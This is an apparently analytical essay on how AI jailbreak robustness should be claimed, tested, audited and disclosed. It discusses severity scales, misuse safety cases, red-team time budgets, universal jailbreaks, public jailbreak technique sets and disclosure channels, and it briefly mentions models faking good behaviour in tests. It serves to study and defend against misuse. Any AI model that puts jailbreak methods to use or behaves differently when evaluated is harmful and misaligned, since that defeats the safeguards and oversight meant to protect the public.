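Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

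On Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, it too would be CJS-0, since other models could produce everything in the report.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it would be a poor measure of how well a system resists attack. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that hacks as well as Mythos 5. Every jailbreak of Fable 5 that enables hacking would then be rated CJS-0, even though Fable's safeguards would be no harder to get past than before. If several companies reason this way, each can excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to the others'.

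### Marking one's own work

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, just as a bug severity scale would if software makers alone rated their own bugs. The rule against lowering a score offers some protection, but it applies only after someone has scored the axes. The most important decision is whether capability gain is zero, because a zero normally ends the process. The June dispute was over that question, and the published comparison with other models came from the company whose product was off the market.

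In Anthropic's favour, it named the models it compared, so anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat the experiment. It has also asked for criticism of the draft and opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

The article also criticises the CJS axes for not recording where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, had a similar problem. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a scoring project for AI flaws. The article's writer is a founding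 member of that project.

CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations on it and test it on other companies' models. The variations would help show what a method can do beyond the examples in the first report. But the government isn't a disinterested judge of Anthropic. When the June order arrived, the company was already fighting another government restriction in court, after a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection. Whatever the officials' motives, a published assessment of the jailbreak would have let outsiders check whether the finding justified the order.

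## What should a robustness claim state, and who should check it?

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand attacks by top experts for several days. Even if everyone had accepted that estimate, officials would still have had to decide whether several days was enough. The answer depends on who wants to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and what they could do once they got past the classifiers.

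Engineers in dangerous industries answer this kind of question with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer might argue that a model isn't capable enough to help anyone cause serious harm. Once a model is that capable, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

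### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out such an argument for an imaginary developer. They want to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from some kind of misuse above a threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. They consider novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

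Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour. So that testers don't keep losing their accounts, the developer tells them when it would have banned them instead of actually banning them, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban. Combining the testers' records gives an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

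Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant would make Q requests a day. After r requests, this person has worked for r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

P(success by day r/Q + E(r), with safeguards) = P(success by day r/Q, without safeguards).

The developer then averages the chance of success over how long people are willing to keep trying, and multiplies that average by the number of attempts per year and the harm each success would cause. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

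In an example with invented numbers, twenty people a year make an attempt. Each needs 300 answers and gets five a day, so the work takes 60 days, and ten of them would persist that long. If every answer takes an extra hour of jailbreaking, the safeguards add 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour days, for a total of 98 days. If only four people would persist for 98 days, the safeguards have cut the number who get all the help they need from ten to four. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak in 40 hours and reuses it is delayed by only five days, which nearly all of the ten would accept. Once somebody posts the jailbreak, others face almost no delay.

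Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. The red team should search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, and the developer should correct the problem within a month of a warning. In a simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a correction within a month would have been fast enough. This approach works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. They leave open how to handle faster harms, which can include hacking.

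### Where the argument is weakest

The hours of red teaming are measured, but much of the rest of the safety case is guesswork. The only evidence for several steps is "expert assessment" of whether the requests are representative, how many people will attempt an attack each year, and how long they will persist. If the true number of attempts is ten times the experts' estimate, the risk is ten times as high too, however good the red team was. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than having no model.

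They also assume that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant. A real attacker would probably look up the most heavily guarded answers elsewhere, so the safeguards would delay them less than the model predicts. Letting the red team answer the easiest requests first makes up for some of this.

Another step is to show that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the possibility that a model fakes good behaviour partly because models in early 2025 didn't seem able to do so reliably. A developer would have to check that again for every new model.

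The argument has about ten supporting claims. If each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 60% of the time. One wrong claim wouldn't make the system dangerous, because the developer can leave a margin by estimating pessimistically throughout. But with too much pessimism, the developer would keep raising alarms over acceptable risks.

The argument also covers only novices with $30,000. It doesn't address governments with biological weapons programmes, which Anthropic worries about too.

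A written safety case would have involved guesswork, but it would still have improved the dispute in June. Officials who thought Anthropic was underestimating the danger could have pointed to the number they disagreed with.

### What a common standard would add

Clymer and colleagues built on a simpler procedure from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped write the safety case. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The first step takes more than a usage policy. Many companies forbid people from using a model for cyberattacks, but that is a rule for users. AISI would have the company turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and name the attackers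 it has in mind.

Two companies could follow all five steps and still publish results that nobody can compare. In 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposed a remedy for one domain. Under the proposal, developers would use shared benchmarks and report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. Requirements would become stricter as models became more useful for biological weapons, and developers would report how they reassessed their safeguards after new findings.

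GovAI also asks for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Without it, a filter that blocks every biology question looks perfect. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes an existing shared benchmark that tests for both kinds of error, giving credit for refusing dangerous requests and for answering safe ones.

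The choice of score also affects which model looks better. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, defines the resilience gap as the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. To illustrate, a model that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5, although it is worse both with and without an attack. The draft reports both grades alongside the gap, and anyone who quotes the gap should do the same.

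GovAI's most useful proposal may be its request for separate results for each major deployment. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic now offers verified life scientists looser biology safeguards than the public gets. A test of the public website doesn't show what someone could do with a scientist's stolen account. A related mistake is to treat a test of what a model can do as a test of what its safeguards prevent. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing reporting methods that distinguish the two kinds of test.

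### A floor

Timm and colleagues propose a rule called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, based on FAR.AI's set of 67 public jailbreak techniques, which the group also used to price attacks. A model meets the standard if no known or readily discoverable combination of the techniques reliably gets the model to give practical help with hacking or with weapons that cause mass casualties.

Failing the standard is strong evidence against a system, because it means the system is vulnerable to public techniques that other companies have already found ways to stop. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the standard, like the leaderboard, leaves out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues say explicitly that meeting it doesn't guarantee security. A government could reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that fails, but it shouldn't treat a pass as permission to use the chatbot for anything sensitive.

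The test is also affordable, since the random search cost no more than about $5,000 for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard would need tightening to work as a legal rule, though. It asks for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", and a company that failed would dispute what those words mean. Companies could also train their filters on the 67 techniques and pass while staying just as vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the list regularly, which should help, but a regulator might also want to keep some of the techniques secret.

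### One claim, written out

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot, Heron 3, is robust to jailbreaks. The chatbot and the numbers below are invented. A justified claim would include the six missing elements and a few more.

| Element | What the company would state |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 3, version of October 1, 2026, on the public website at default settings, with input filter 7 and output filter 4. Business accounts and scientists' accounts are excluded. |
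| Success | One method gets answers to at least 8 of 10 secret questions about biological weapons, each at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's. Two outside biologists do the grading. |
| Access | The attacker sees only finished answers, but has read a full description of the filters. |
| Budget | One specialist has 200 hours over eight weeks and $10,000 for queries, new accounts and other AI models. |
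| Strength of the claim | Fewer than one in four such attackers would succeed. |
| Evidence | Twelve outside specialists each used the whole budget on the unchanged system, and all failed. In a practice version, the same people had found 9 of 10 planted weaknesses. |
| Cost to other users | The filters block 2% of harmless questions on a shared biology benchmark. |
| Date | The tests ran from October 5 to November 27, 2026. |
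| What would refute it | Somebody publishes a method that works, so that later attackers can copy it. |
| What would suspend it | One attacker within these limits succeeds, and an independent tester reproduces the result. |
| When it lapses | February 28, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or a filter, or if a new kind of attack defeats similar filters. |

The strongest claim that twelve failures can support is "fewer than one in four", because the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/12. To claim fewer than one in twenty, the company would need 60 specialists to fail. Even the weaker claim assumes that the twelve didn't all try the same things.

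A single success wouldn't refute the claim, since it allows for up to a quarter of attackers succeeding. But if a thirteenth specialist succeeded, the upper limit would rise to about 32%, and the company could no longer justify the figure of "one in four". It should then suspend the claim and test again.

The resulting claim is much less impressive than "robust to jailbreaks", but a regulator can use it in a safety case. In the earlier example, 200 hours of extra work would delay an attacker by 25 working days, and the regulator could then ask how many people would give up before day 85. The claim also makes clear what the company hasn't shown. The table doesn't rule out that someone who wants one dangerous answer rather than eight could get it in an afternoon.

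### Why the claim expires

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for which content to block, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable now passes about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now Opus 5.

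This was probably a good decision, because the old classifier had blocked people who wanted to understand their own lab results. But FAR.AI had tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its finding of no universal biology jailbreaks applies to a system that Anthropic no longer runs. The product's name stayed the same, so a customer who read the July result in September could easily have missed the change.

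Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes. Its announcement doesn't report how long the classifier withstood attempts to get past it. Loosening the classifier didn't necessarily make it easier to defeat, because Anthropic may have trained it to recognise harmless questions better. But an attacker who disguises a dangerous request as a patient's question now has more permitted questions to imitate, and only a new round of attacks would show whether that helps the attacker.

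Updates can also strengthen one part of a system and weaken another. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Goel and colleagues advise companies to test again after a model update, after a change in how people use the system, and when a new class of attack appears. A fixed expiry date for the claim is still worth having because attackers improve even when nobody announces it. For the same reason, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the whole safety case as an ongoing process. An expiry period of three months seems reasonable for a public chatbot, given how often stronger models come out, but no data supports that figure.

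### The company and its auditor

The developer has to do most of the testing, since it has the source code, the unprotected model and the logs of failed attacks. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Clymer and colleagues propose paying red-teamers a bonus for getting past the safeguards and barring them from owning shares in the company, because shareholders gain when the model is released. This addresses the testers' incentives, but managers still decide which results to publish and what counts as a success.

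An outside auditor could check those decisions. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

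| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. It is also unclear whether anyone will audit resistance to jailbreaks. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That mainly concerns what models do on their own, so an auditor could confirm that such controls exist without trying a jailbreak. The companies could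 interpret the phrase "monitor model safety" to include jailbreaks if they want to.

Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which could give auditors a reason to be lenient, as can happen in paid product certification. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Auditors should also have the right to publish a summary that the company dislikes, whoever appoints them.

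Outside testers can protect their independence in other ways. SecureBio, which runs biology tests for AI developers, gives companies only overall scores on its private tests so they can't tune a model to particular questions. It also forbids them from training on its tests.

### Government testers

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can draw on classified information about real attackers. techUK (2024) reported that Britain's institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it didn't intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". This is sensible, but it means someone else has to decide whether a result is good enough.

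Governments also have their own interests. The administration that issued the June order against Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the company. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials as improvising, with concerns about Fable's safeguards passing through informal channels. A standing procedure, written before anyone knows which company it will hurt, would be fairer and probably quicker.

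### Somewhere to report a jailbreak

The Heron claim is suspended if one attacker succeeds. That condition is useless if a successful attacker has nobody to report the attack to, or if the company alone decides whether the result counts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that both problems are common. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered definite ways to report jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then graded their work by criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

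In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from replying, because a record of a warning could help someone prove negligence. So when a company with no proper reporting channel says it knows of no universal jailbreak, that is almost no evidence that none exists.

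After the June order, Anthropic set up a much better arrangement for hacking. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, though the programme doesn't pay. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they and Anthropic have agreed on the timing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports all year, grade them by one published standard, warn every affected company at once, and allow publication after a limited period for repairs. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software security methods could be adapted to AI safeguards. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports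 about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, so both would benefit from better treatment of testers. Their proposal is still good, but it assumes that a company can fix the fault before the waiting period ends. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Neither answer helps with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

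### What to keep secret

Some secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak or a model's answer about nerve agents is dangerous whoever publishes it, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but they object to agreements that stop people from ever mentioning that a jailbreak existed, or from warning a government or another company.

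Timm and colleagues found a workable compromise. They sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, published a version without the operational details, and offered the full report to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. In its principles, AISI similarly suggests publishing the developer's justification, redacted where necessary.

Companies can also use danger as an excuse for disclosing little. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that developers often disclose very little about how they test for biological risk, and doubted that the need to hide dangerous information fully explains it. Nothing in the Heron table would help anyone build a weapon. A company can publish how many people attacked its system, for how long, with what access and with what result, while keeping the prompts and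 answers private.

Readers would still have to trust that the restricted part matches the summary. Goel and colleagues want companies to keep a log of every prompt, answer and model version, along with a registry of hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. If a company published the hash of its full test log on the day the tests ended, an auditor who opened the log a year later could check that nobody had edited it since.
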